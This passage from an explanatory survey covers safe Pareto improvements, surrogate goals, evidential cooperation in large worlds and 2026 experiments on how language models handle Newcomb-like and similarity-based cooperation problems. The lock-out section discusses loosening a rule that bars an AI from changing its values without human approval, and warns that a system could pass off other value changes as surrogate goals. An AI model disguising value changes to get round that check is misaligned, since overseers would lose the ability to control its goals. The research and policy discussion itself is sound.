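The proofs also assume that the players know each other's payoffs, read each other's code exactly and submit their programs independently. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument doesn't need independent choices, but says this still needs checking. An agent that moves first might influence what others commit to, and its willingness to renegotiate might reveal something about its position.

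DiGiovanni has since found a weakness in the program that guarantees the floor. The program offers the floor even to an opponent that has become more aggressive in renegotiation, so the opponent risks little by bargaining harder. The natural fix is to withdraw the offer from any opponent that bargains harder because of it. An opponent that wanted the floor would then have no reason to bargain harder, which also supports the assumption that others won't punish renegotiation.

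But that support depends on opponents looking closely at what a program does. They might instead use a crude test, such as whether a program accepts SPIs at all, and demand more from every program that does because they take acceptance as a sign that it will give way. Such an opponent might also refuse SPIs itself.

### Settling a dispute with a harmless game

Nathaniel Sauerberg and Caspar Oesterheld proposed another kind of SPI in 2026. As DiGiovanni summarizes it, the parties choose a "token game" and a rule that translates each of its outcomes into an outcome of the real dispute. Their delegates play the token game, and the parties then carry out the corresponding real outcome. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's earlier approach, the delegates still choose real actions, but with altered payoffs.

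For example, two drivers could replace a real game of Chicken with a version played on a screen. If one driver swerves on the screen, she gives way on the road. If they crash on the screen, each pays a fine equivalent to losing 2, instead of losing 10 in a real crash. In the earlier version of Chicken, each driver drove on with probability 1/10 and had an average payoff of −0.1. If they play the same way on the screen, the average rises to −0.02.

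The drivers therefore have to treat a crash on the screen as real. If they thought only about the fine, each would drive on half the time and average −0.5, which is worse than playing on the road. Delegates could avoid this problem if they cared about their scores in the token game and had no stake in the real dispute. For agents that care about the real result, something else has to keep their behaviour the same.

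### Why choose an SPI over a third option?

An SPI guarantees an improvement on what the agents would otherwise have done, but another instruction may serve one of them even better. For example, Aliceland could tell its delegate to accept nothing less than the whole territory. If Bobbesia's delegate would give way, Aliceland would do better than under either the original game or an SPI. Oesterheld and Conitzer's theory guarantees only that the new game improves on the original, so it doesn't show that Aliceland should choose the new game over every other instruction. Oesterheld has called this a gap in the theoretical justification for SPIs.

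One reply is to find a transformation that improves on every strategy an agent might consider. Renegotiation programs come close. If Aliceland decides an uncompromising program is best, it can add renegotiation to that program and, under the assumptions above, do at least as well as it would with the original. The comparison then doesn't depend on treating any one program as the default.

Oesterheld suggests that an agent adopt a surrogate goal first and only then consider other commitments. If Bob has already given his agent a surrogate goal, the agent can still decide to be tough, but by then it has something to lose from the threats it will face. This reply depends on the agent being able to make the decisions in that order.

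### Would milder conflict lead to higher demands?

Making clashes less destructive can tempt each agent to lock in more often. In the table at the start of this section, when d = 60 and a clash no longer destroys the extra 50 units, an agent that expects the other to lock in 10% of the time gets 54 on average by locking in and 49 by waiting. Insurance creates the same problem when people who have it take more risks.

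DiGiovanni discusses two conditions that could prevent this. Participation independence means that an agent demands what it would have demanded if the other side hadn't taken part in the SPI, so taking part doesn't weaken the other side's bargaining position. Foreknowledge independence means that an agent demands what it would have demanded if it had known, before setting its demand, that the other side wouldn't take part.

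An agent can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. In DiGiovanni's example, an agent demands 60% whether or not its opponent takes part, but would have demanded 50% if it had known in advance that the opponent wouldn't. The agent demands more because it expects conflict to be mild, even though its demand doesn't respond to the opponent's choice.

DiGiovanni considers the argument for foreknowledge independence less clear than the one for participation independence, but the demand game suggests a reason to want foreknowledge independence too. Suppose both agents expect an SPI to soften any clash, so each locks in a demand for 60 in 20% of cases. Neither changes its demand based on whether the other takes part, so participation independence is satisfied. Both would still use the SPI, since it spares them 50 units in a clash. But each expects 48 units, compared with 49 if nobody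 had thought of the SPI. Even if agents provably gain by renegotiating, given the programs they start with, the prospect of renegotiation can change those programs.

Foreknowledge independence would also limit the damage when others refuse to take part. If developers give their system an SPI and it raises its demands because it expects conflict to be mild, it will fight more often against systems that reject SPIs, and those conflicts will be as destructive as before.

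A later post, summarized on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, gives three reasons why an agent might do better by opting out of an SPI: higher demands, the problem of choosing among SPIs, and the chance to signal aggressiveness. The post also examines when each obstacle can be overcome.

### What would the agent have demanded otherwise?

Both conditions compare an agent's actual demand with one it would have made in a different situation. When players submit programs simultaneously, participation independence is easy to check because neither player could have responded to the other's choice of program, and each can see from the code that the demand stays the same whether or not the other program renegotiates.

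Foreknowledge independence is harder to check, because the code shows what a program demands but not what its author would have written with different expectations. Outside the formal game, even participation independence may require a claim about what a deterministic agent would have done against a different opponent, which is a logical counterfactual. If the parties can't verify such claims, an agent may fear that others will exploit its willingness to soften a conflict.

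Bob might avoid the problem by giving his AI agent a surrogate goal and leaving all the bargaining to it. Other agents would only have to verify that he had changed its goals, not what it would have demanded otherwise. An agent that truly cares about preventing Alice from burning money has no reason to become reckless when she threatens to burn it. DiGiovanni treats this approach as a possibility that still needs research.

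The order of events would then matter a lot. If Bob chose his demands first, knowing that his agent would later have a surrogate goal, he could be reckless because he wouldn't suffer if someone carried out a threat. Oesterheld extends this worry to decisions made years in advance. Someone who plans to hand their resources to an AI with a surrogate goal in 20 years might train other systems differently in the meantime because they expect threats to be harmless. They would need to keep the plan from changing any such decision, including ones that don't look like bargaining.

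### How early decisions could rule out SPIs

The Center on Long-Term Risk held a workshop on SPIs in February 2026 and published its agenda in April, according to the center's *Summer Update 2026*. The main concern in the agenda is that AI systems or the people overseeing them could lose the chance to use SPIs before they understand its value. DiGiovanni calls this lock-out and distinguishes losing the ability to use an SPI from losing the incentive.

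An apparently sensible safety rule could prevent an AI system from adopting a surrogate goal. Suppose developers forbid their system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the surviving system could never adopt a surrogate goal, even if this would prevent further destruction. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't reach any humans. The exception would have to be narrow, since a system could try to pass off other value changes as surrogate goals.

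Bad timing could remove the incentive. If surrogate goals work only when agents adopt them before making other bargaining commitments, a system that locks in a demand first may not be trusted when it adopts a surrogate goal later. If SPIs are harder to arrange once one side has committed, a system that waits too long may lose the chance to arrange one. Waiting can therefore be risky, although committing too hastily could also be a mistake.

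The agenda is to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out SPIs, work out which conditions agents need to meet, and persuade AI companies to keep the option open where doing so takes little effort. DiGiovanni acknowledges that interventions to prevent lock-out could have large harmful side effects, and so proposes focusing on clear mistakes in reasoning rather than changing how models bargain in general.

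DiGiovanni also concedes in the agenda that SPIs will "likely be used by default" once AI systems are advanced enough to cause a catastrophe. He still thinks the work is worth doing, because default use is arguably not overwhelmingly likely and the conflicts that SPIs could prevent would do so much harm. Generally more capable systems may not reason carefully about unfamiliar ways of bargaining, and they or their overseers could rule out SPIs by mistake.

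## Coordination between agents that never interact

Safe Pareto improvements need parties that can check each other's instructions. Agents that will never communicate can't do this, but they may still have a reason to cooperate if they think alike, because each agent's choice is then evidence about the other's.

### How alike two agents must be

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3. Suppose you think the other player will cooperate with probability x if you cooperate, and with probability y if you defect. Under EDT, your options are worth

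- cooperating: 3x
- defecting: 4y + (1 − y) = 1 + 3y.

You therefore cooperate when

x − y > 1/3.

The probability that the other player cooperates if you cooperate (x) has to exceed the probability that they cooperate if you defect (y) by more than 1/3. With an exact copy, x is 1 and y is 0. The earlier threshold, a two-thirds chance that the other player matches your choice, is the case where x is 2/3 and y is 1/3.

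Jim Buhler's *Appendix* on players who aren't sure how alike they are shows how the case for cooperating weakens as they become less likely to reason alike. Let α be the probability that the other player's reasoning matches yours and leads it to the same choice. Otherwise, it decides independently of you and cooperates with probability g. The other player therefore cooperates with probability α + (1 − α)g if you cooperate and (1 − α)g if you defect, a difference of α. Cooperating is worth 3α − 1 more than defecting, which is 2 for an exact copy, 0.5 if α is one half, and −0.7 if α is one tenth.

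g drops out because cooperating costs 1 whatever the other player does. If a lone defector got 5 instead of 4, you would cooperate only if α were above (1 + g)/(3 + g). This threshold lies between 1/3 and 1/2 depending on g, so you might also have to guess how often unrelated agents cooperate.

Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are not between near-copies. In the traditional version, each player knows little about how the other decides. Neal argues that defecting is then correct, just as taking both boxes is correct in an impersonal version of Newcomb's problem.

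### From one partner to very many

A weak correlation can be enough to make cooperation worthwhile if there are many other players. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* adapts a game from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike each receive a letter and must answer C or D without talking to the others. A person who answers C gives each of the other 19 people $2, while a person who answers D gets $5. Each person gets $5 if everyone answers D and $38 if everyone answers C.

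If your answering C raises each other person's probability of answering C by δ, you can expect 38 × δ dollars more from them. The extra money is worth giving up $5 for when δ is above 5/38, or about 13%. With a million other players, δ only has to be above 0.00025%. Hofstadter called cooperating for this reason superrationality.

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) applies the same reasoning to the whole universe:

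1. The universe is probably very large, and most of it is too far away for us ever to affect or observe. It may contain a vast number of other civilizations.
2. Some agents in those civilizations think about choices like this one in much the same way as you do.
3. Some of them value different things from you, and care about what happens in your part of the universe as well as their own.
4. You can sometimes do much more for their values than for your own at the same cost.
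5. If you do so, this is evidence that similar agents elsewhere are doing the same for your values.

In Oesterheld's example, you care only about reducing suffering and live where little suffering remains. You could do 1 more unit of good by your own values, or 100 units by the values of agents who also care about art, science and happy lives. Elsewhere, an agent who cares about art lives in a world full of art and misery, and could relieve the misery with little effort.

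An agent may help one agent and be helped by a different one. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a 2024 list of objections and replies, considers a case where Alice's choice influences Bob's in this non-causal sense, Bob's influences Charlie's, and Charlie's influences Alice's. It suggests that Alice should help Charlie, because if she helps the agent whose choice influences hers, she can expect Bob to do the same, which in his case means helping Alice. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* looks for a joint policy that every agent expects to benefit from following, given how much influence each thinks it has on the others.

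Your choice is also evidence about agents who share your values, and your values lose out when those agents help others. Suppose there are equal numbers of two kinds of agents, and each agent can produce 1 unit for its own values or 3 for the other kind's. If you help the other kind, this raises the chance that each agent with your values does so by a, and the chance that each agent with the other values helps yours by b. In a very large world, your own unit hardly counts, so you should help when 3b is greater than a, or

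b/a > 1/3.

With a single partner, you are the only agent on your side, so a is 1 and this is the condition from the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a large world, your correlation with agents who have other values matters only relative to your correlation with agents who share yours, so it doesn't matter if both are tiny.

### Choosing a compromise without talking

Even agents who all want to cooperate have to settle on the same compromise. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats this as a bargaining problem, although the agents never bargain. In one example, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and they live in separate universes. Alice's utility is the total number of units the two spend on her goal. Bob's goal has diminishing returns in each universe, where spending k units on it gives him √(2k) utility.

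If each pursues only their own goal, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.2. If each spends 2 units on Bob's goal and the rest on Alice's, she gets 11 and he gets 4. Both also gain if each spends only 1.4 units on Bob's goal, which gives Alice 12.2 and Bob about 3.3. The Nash solution lies between these two agreements, at about 11.3 for Alice and 3.8 for Bob.

Treutlein proves that a compromise can be efficient only if all the cooperators maximize the same weighted sum of their utilities. Oesterheld would choose weights that give everyone the same gains. Another way to set weights is to rescale each agent's utilities so that they vary by the same amount, but Treutlein objects that this can leave some agents worse off than if nobody had cooperated. He prefers to choose the outcome directly and suggests the Nash bargaining solution, because its axioms are simple enough that distant agents might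 also settle on it.

In the full model, agents don't know who else exists, what others value or what they can do. Each agent has a type, which covers its values and its situation, and uses its own type as evidence about others. A compromise benefits an agent if what it can expect from other types outweighs what it loses when agents of its own type compromise. In the example with 1 and 3 units, let p be the probability that another agent is of the other type. If everyone takes part, the compromise benefits an agent when 3p > 1 − p, which means p is above 1/4. An agent can also build doubts about whether others reason similarly into p.

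The gains can shrink quickly as p falls. Suppose each agent divides its resources between the two types' goals, and the value of each goal is the square root of what the agent spends on it. With both types in the same position, the best compromise is:

| Chance that another agent is of the other type | Share spent on the other type's goal | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
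| 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

This pattern is called a double decrease because a lower p means that fewer agents can help you and that each gives you a smaller share. With logarithmic returns, which diminish faster, the gains fall more slowly.

Treutlein uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium to show that such compromises can be stable. In a dependency equilibrium, the players have joint beliefs about what everyone will do, and any action a player might take is at least as good as the alternatives, when each action is judged by what the player would expect the others to do if they took it. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma qualifies. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that Spohn defends these equilibria both as rational and as a good description of how people behave. Treutlein proves that every Pareto improvement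 on an ordinary equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. The theorem therefore supports many rival compromises as strongly as it supports the Nash solution.

The model also leaves the disagreement point open. It could be what happens when everyone pursues their own values, or it could depend on threats, in which case the Nash solution can leave an agent worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Some agents might also do better by forming a smaller group and compromising only among themselves. Whether any compromise gives no group a reason to leave depends on how the agents outside the group would respond. Treutlein assumes that the agents' choices are correlated and doesn't try to explain why they would be.

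### Trading with a predicted partner

ECL relies on similarity between agents, but dissimilar agents could also trade if each could predict the other. *Acausal Trade*, a reference page on LessWrong, gives the example of one agent whose goal needs a lot of time and another whose goal needs a lot of space. If the first is in a universe with plenty of space and little time, it pursues the second's goal. In the reverse situation, the second pursues the first's goal. Each does this because it expects that if it refused, the other would have predicted the refusal and refused too.

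For such coordination to work, each agent must think it likely enough that a suitable partner exists, know what the partner wants, and predict how the partner's behaviour depends on its own. Each must also be powerful enough to offer something worthwhile. An agent can't gain by backing out if its partner would have foreseen it, just as the hitchhiker can't gain by planning to keep the money.

ECL doesn't require you to identify a partner or check that it keeps its side of the bargain. In the discussion of *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, one participant observes that learning a lot about the other agent seems to help prediction-based trade but hurt ECL. If you already know what an agent will do, your choice is no longer evidence about it.

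Treutlein thinks people might be able to practise ECL, while trade by mutual simulation is probably feasible only for superhuman AI. But he sees no principled line between the two practices. Even in ECL, to work out what a similar agent would do if you cooperated, you have to consider how it reasons about agents like you, while it considers how you reason about agents like it.

### Threats and shared norms

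If distant agents can trade by prediction, they might also be able to make threats. An agent could resolve to harm something you value in its part of the universe unless it predicts that you will do what it wants. It can gain from this only if you would work out that the threat exists and give in. A policy of refusing therefore removes the incentive to make the threat, as it does with ordinary blackmail under FDT.

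Refusing to give in to a threat doesn't protect you from an agent that predicts badly, or from one that commits to its threat without considering your response. But if you can't predict distant agents in detail, you have little reason to give in to any particular threat, because for every agent that might punish an action, you can imagine another that might punish the opposite.

Andrew Critch argues that people have paid too much attention to individual deals and threats of this kind. Simulating another civilization that is simulating yours takes far more computation than reasoning about it. An argument about what both sides will do can support itself without an endless chain of simulations, as it does for programs that cooperate by Löb's theorem. Doing what a great many civilizations would approve of is also more efficient than searching for one trading partner. Critch therefore expects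 norms that many kinds of reasoners could work out and endorse to matter more than individual trades.

Critch's main candidates are norms about respecting boundaries, such as not entering someone's home, or another civilization's territory, without consent. These are ordinary human norms, and he thinks moral philosophers have in effect been looking for such norms all along. He doesn't claim that everyone will follow them. People often treat each other badly, and he strongly suspects that AI systems won't automatically discover and obey them.

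The argument about cost is convincing, but the choice of norms is more speculative. Self-supporting reasoning can sustain many agreements, just as many outcomes can be equilibria when programs read each other's code. Whether distant civilizations would settle on boundaries depends on what they are like.

### Should evidence of this kind guide action?

If the correlations are strong enough, it follows by arithmetic that an agent who cooperates should expect better results for its values. A causal decision theorist can accept this and still refuse to cooperate, because its choice won't change what distant agents do, and helping them uses resources that could have served its own values. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) adds that it would be foolish to cooperate with such an agent, since it won't cooperate in return. But a common ancestor who cared about all the agents would want every one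 of them to cooperate, and causal decision theorists who can bind themselves in advance could reach the same result.

One reply is that CDT gives bad advice in other cases. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* describes a problem by Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer in which a seller offers you two boxes for $1 each, and you may buy at most one. She has put $3 in each box she predicted you wouldn't buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. At least one box must contain $3, so under CDT you value at least one of them at $1.50 or more, and you buy it. But the box you buy contains $3 only a quarter of the time, so you lose 25 cents on average. If, the day before, the seller offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents, a CDT agent pays her, although it could decline to buy a box for free. Versions of CDT that stick to an earlier plan avoid this trap.

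Another reply is a wager proposed by William MacAskill and others. If you give EDT even a modest probability, the effects it counts across a large world may be so much greater than the causal ones that you should follow EDT. This requires comparing the stakes under two rival theories of what matters in a decision. Even the ECL supporters who listed the objections dislike the wager for someone who is nearly certain of CDT, because she would then be acting on a possibility she finds absurd.

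### Knowing one's own motives

EDT may not recommend cooperation either. Suppose you and a distant agent both tend to be generous because evolution shaped you in similar ways. If you already know how generous you are, cooperating gives you no new evidence about evolution, and so none about the other agent. Defenders of EDT developed this argument, called the tickle defence, to show that EDT doesn't recommend avoiding smoking in the smoking lesion problem. Once you have noticed your urge to smoke, smoking is no further evidence that you have the lesion. DiGiovanni uses the same argument to conclude that most supposed everyday examples of Newcomb's problem aren't real ones.

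The argument doesn't remove all the evidence, because you can know your motives without knowing what you will conclude from them. An exact copy of you is working towards the same conclusion, so your choice is still evidence about its choice. But the remaining correlation is only with agents who reason similarly, which probably means agents who also take this kind of evidence seriously. As in commitment races, two agents with the same decision theory may still reason differently.

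Buhler (2023), in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, argues that such correlations are fragile, though he has since changed some of his views. A person might respond differently to the same argument depending on her mood or on who presents it, so she may not even be correlated with herself a few hours later. Agents whose reasoning matches closely probably have a similar origin, which would tend to give them similar values. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, also thinks agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values.

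This is the most damaging practical objection, because ECL depends on the ratio b/a. If your helping others raises the chance by 3 percentage points that agents with your values do the same, and by half a point that agents with other values do, the ratio is 1/6. In the example with 1 and 3 units, helping others would then be a net loss for your values, however large the universe is.

Supporters reply that agents with very different values can face the same abstract choice of whether to commit to benefiting everyone who practises ECL. Their choices could be strongly correlated even if their later actions had nothing in common. One reader doubts that people can make this commitment, because when the time comes to act they will face a specific decision, and what they choose will mainly be evidence about agents in that situation.

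### What would make an estimate correct?

The probabilities in evidential decision theory (EDT) are an agent's own expectations, so two agents can disagree about them. If they disagree about how often a program cooperates, they can run it and see. But they may also disagree about what the program would do if one of them chose differently, and they can test only the choice that is actually made.

Suppose Alice and Bob play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, and each thinks that cooperating would raise the other's chance of cooperating by 20 percentage points. Both defect, and neither learns whether cooperating would have changed the other's choice. If each had thought the increase was 50 points, both would have cooperated, and that result would have been just as consistent with their belief. The five-and-ten agent never discovers its mistake for a similar reason.

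So no fact seems to make one estimate correct, and very capable agents could settle on different ones. If Alice's estimate is 20 points and Bob's is 50, she defects and he cooperates. Talking may not help, because they could also disagree about what their statements are evidence of.

The best reply is that the general methods an agent needs to predict programs well will also shape its estimates about choices that never happen. If only a few methods work well, capable agents may end up with similar estimates. Agents could also occasionally cooperate at random to see what follows, but this might disrupt cooperation that was already working. How far their estimates would converge depends on how such agents learn.

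### One's place in a large world

The gain from ECL also depends on what you infer from your own values. In Treutlein's model, having those values is evidence that others share them. If you thought two types were equally common and then lowered the other type's share to 25% after learning your own type, the gain in the table above would fall from 41% to 5%. An agent that didn't treat its own values as evidence would still expect a 41% gain.

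Another question is whether your existence is evidence that the world contains many agents like you. Suppose a fair coin toss creates either one copy of you or ten. Each copy can accept a bet that wins $1 if there are ten copies and loses $50 if there is one, and you care about the copies' total winnings. Before the toss, a policy of accepting has an expected value of ½ × $10 − ½ × $50 = −$20. But if you take your existence as evidence for more copies, the probability of ten becomes 10/11. EDT also counts every copy's winnings, so accepting now seems to be worth (10/11) × $10 − (1/11) × $50, or about $4.50. This calculation counts the copies twice, once in the probability and once in the winnings. *Anthropic decision theory* avoids this by working out the best decision without first assigning a probability to being any particular copy.

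If the universe is infinite, cooperating might seem no better than defecting, because giving $2 to each of infinitely many copies produces the same infinite total as giving $1 to each. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* argues that infinite worlds are a problem for every view that adds up value, and that giving $2 would still be better under several proposed solutions.

### Could anyone observe the similarity?

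Nobody can observe agents beyond the reach of any signal, so evidence about them would have to come indirectly from reasoners on Earth, for instance from whether people or AI systems with different origins reach the same conclusions about these problems. DiGiovanni sees no clear reason to expect evolution or competition to favour agents who act on non-causal correlations, since a CDT agent can often get the same benefits by committing in advance. Some AI training methods even seem to favour CDT-like behaviour.

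Agreement is easier to measure than correlation. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) scores the similarity of two language models by how often they give the same answers to questions like Newcomb's problem, where random answers would match about 34% of the time. But if two agents each cooperate 90% of the time, independently of each other, their choices match 82% of the time, even though neither choice is evidence about the other and x − y is zero. To estimate x − y, a researcher would need to find out whether the agents' choices vary together and what the agents already knew about themselves when they chose.

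Current estimates of ECL's importance are therefore mostly personal judgments. Oesterheld has estimated that acting on ECL would benefit his values as much as multiplying his resources, and those of similar agents who share his values, by 1.5 to 5. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) did some of the early research on ECL, but it is not currently one of CLR's priorities, according to CLR's *Overview*.

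Better evidence about other agents could also weaken the case for cooperating with them. Oesterheld argues that your choice is stronger evidence about other agents when you know little else about them, which is one reason he expects superrationality to matter less between people on Earth. If you could see through a telescope exactly what a distant agent had done, your own choice would no longer be evidence about whether it had cooperated.

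## What present AI systems do when given these problems

Researchers can now give many of these problems to language models and record their choices. The results can show how particular systems reason, whether they treat a similar agent's choice as evidence, and whether developers can give them a disposition such as a surrogate goal. So far, we know these things only about the models tested. The results can't settle whether taking one box in Newcomb's problem is right, because that is a normative question.

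### Skill at decision theory and the theory a model favours

A model that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem may favour CDT, or it may have misunderstood the problem. DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions that grew out of a 2024 paper by Caspar Oesterheld and others, tests understanding and preference separately. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the benchmark has 407 skill questions with correct answers, such as what CDT would recommend in a given situation. Another 130 questions, which have no correct answer, test which theory the model favours. Random guessing would get 40% of the skill questions right.

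Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the skill questions correctly, so these questions can hardly distinguish the best models any more. When a model with such a high score rejects CDT's advice, misunderstanding the theory is probably not the reason.

The 2024 paper found that more skilled models tend to agree more with EDT. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, found the same for newer models. It also found that skill and agreement with EDT both rise when a model uses more computation on a question.

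The attitude questions don't show that better reasoners converge on EDT, because they measure agreement only with CDT and EDT, and FDT seems to give the same answer as EDT on most of them. Anthropic examined 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT gives the same answer as EDT, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT gives the same answer as CDT, and it chose that answer 10 times. FDT therefore fits these choices better than EDT does, although Anthropic had to rely on the model's own account of what FDT recommends.

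In one question on which the theories differ, an agent faces a possible scandal that would cost it $150 million. A perfect predictor sends the agent a letter to ask for $100 million in exactly two cases: there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. Once the letter arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so EDT recommends paying. But if the chance of a scandal is s, a policy of paying costs an average of 150s + 100(1 − s) million dollars, compared with 150s million for a policy of refusing. Mythos 5 refused, as both FDT and CDT recommend.

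An informal check from early 2026, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, supports the same conclusion. In it, the models took one box in Newcomb's problem and chose to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. FDT recommends both choices, but so does EDT if the tickle defence works.

Some attitude questions are also poor measures of which decision theory a model favours. One example, from a comment on the blog post *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, is whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer after noticing that the program will learn to behave more like CDT than EDT. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counts as the CDT answer, but someone who prefers EDT could easily think no warning is necessary.

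### Cooperation based on similarity

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) gives a theory of how agents could cooperate when they know only how similar they are. Each player submits a policy to play the Prisoner's Dilemma on its behalf. Before choosing, each policy receives a single number that measures how differently the two policies make this decision.

In the paper's simplest example, each policy is a threshold, and it cooperates if the number it receives is no higher. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy. If both players submit a threshold of 1, their policies always cooperate.

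Suppose one player lowers its threshold to 1 − t, where t is at most one half. The gap becomes t, so that player's policy defects with probability 2t and the other's defects with probability t. With the payoffs used in earlier sections, the player gains 2t from its own defections and loses 3t from the other's, for a net loss of t, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. A CDT agent has reason to submit the cooperative policy because its choice of policy affects the number that the other policy receives.

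*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* proves that players who see only a single number for how much they differ can, with the right measure of difference, sustain every cooperative outcome they could sustain with full access to each other's code. More natural measures support fewer outcomes. In games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, under a few further conditions, the best equilibrium is unique and gives both players the same payoff. This avoids much of the difficulty of choosing among equilibria that arises when programs read each other's code.

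Learning agents don't necessarily find the cooperative equilibrium. In the paper's experiments, policies that started out random and took turns learning the best response to each other usually ended up defecting. Policies that were first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and to respond selfishly to random policies reached partly cooperative equilibria when they later trained against each other.

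In August 2026, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tested whether language models cooperate more when told how similar the other player is. Nine models played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, with similarity scores from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 and ten samples of each decision. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. As the score rose, the models responded very differently:

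| Model | Effect of a higher similarity score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Switched sharply from defection to full cooperation |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Moved to full cooperation over several steps |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Also moved from defection to full cooperation |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at higher scores |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Always defected |
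| GPT-4o | Mixed both actions at every score, cooperating slightly more as it rose |

The six models in the first three rows reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. The researchers had another model search the players' written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. The players treated their own payoffs as important throughout but rarely mentioned the total payoff to both players. Arguments from superrationality became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of the reasoning. So the models seem to have cooperated largely because they expected to benefit. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker, even at a score of 100%.

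The score in the 2026 experiment was fixed before the game, so a model couldn't lower it by defecting, and a CDT agent would therefore defect at every score. In the 2022 paper, by contrast, a less cooperative policy would look less similar to the other player's.

How high the score should be before a model cooperates depends partly on how the model interprets it. Many of the models took the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. On this reading, cooperating has the higher expected payoff in the study's game if the score is above 50%. A few models assumed that the other player would otherwise make the opposite choice, which raises the threshold. With the payoffs used in earlier sections, the thresholds would be 1/3 on the first reading and 2/3 on the second. A model that defects at 50% may therefore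 be using the same decision theory as one that cooperates at 50%.

A more serious problem is that the source of the score made little difference to most of the models' choices. The researchers told five models that the score was based on one of ten tests, including moral dilemmas, expert knowledge, Newcomb-like problems, random die rolls and coin tosses. Matching coin tosses are no evidence about what another player will do, so under EDT they give no reason to cooperate. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified matching die rolls or coin tosses as uninformative, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%.

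Other details of the prompt also affected whether models cooperated. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described the score as measuring differences rather than similarities.

The models also tended to overestimate how similar they were. On a difficult exam of expert knowledge, their answers differed so much that they nearly always defected when given a similarity score based on actual agreement. Their average payoff was 1.02, barely above the payoff for mutual defection. Each model then read another's answers and reasoning, without seeing its own answers, and judged how similar the two were. When the models played using these judgments, the average payoff rose to 1.62. Overestimating similarity helped both players here, but a model that cooperates because of a misleading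 score is easy to exploit.

### Does training against copies favour CDT?

Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, pointed out that AI developers face two questions, which decision theory is correct and how to build a system that follows it. They may also instill a decision theory by accident. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Anthropic notes an argument that this could favour CDT, because many such methods select actions that cause a high reward. The 2024 paper behind DTBench asked whether training on Newcomb-like problems would make a model favour CDT more generally, even in abstract discussion.

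*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports an experiment on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi played against copies of itself in a game where a player who cooperates loses 1 point and the other player gains 2. The researchers sampled 16 responses to each prompt, graded each by its average score against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

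If 8 of the 16 responses cooperate, each cooperator scores about −0.07 and each defector about 1.07. The average is 0.5, so training makes defection more likely. If all 16 cooperate, each scores 1, but training reinforces only responses that score above the group's average, so it does not reinforce cooperation.

After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to answer that CDT is the correct decision theory. On the DTBench attitude questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Kimi answered yes in 18 of 20 tries, up from none before training.

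This is good evidence that such training can change a model's general views, but weaker evidence that it selects for CDT itself. One reader who generally prefers FDT thought that FDT should also recommend defecting in this setup, and suggested that Kimi may have moved towards CDT because people associate CDT with defection and because CDT's argument for defecting is simpler.

Training against copies can push a model toward or away from cooperation, depending partly on how the training assigns rewards. A group with k cooperators has an average score of k/16, so a method that rewarded whole groups for high averages would favour cooperation.

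The researchers chose a simple setup in which the pressure towards CDT would be easy to observe, and they have no good estimate of its size in ordinary training. They expect it to be weaker and noisier in more varied environments, and think other training might easily override it. The best evidence so far against a strong effect is that leading models don't favour CDT, even though companies routinely train them with reinforcement learning. When the researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol which theory they preferred, each chose FDT all 100 times. Future models could differ if companies train them much more heavily in competition with their own copies.

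### Giving a model a surrogate goal

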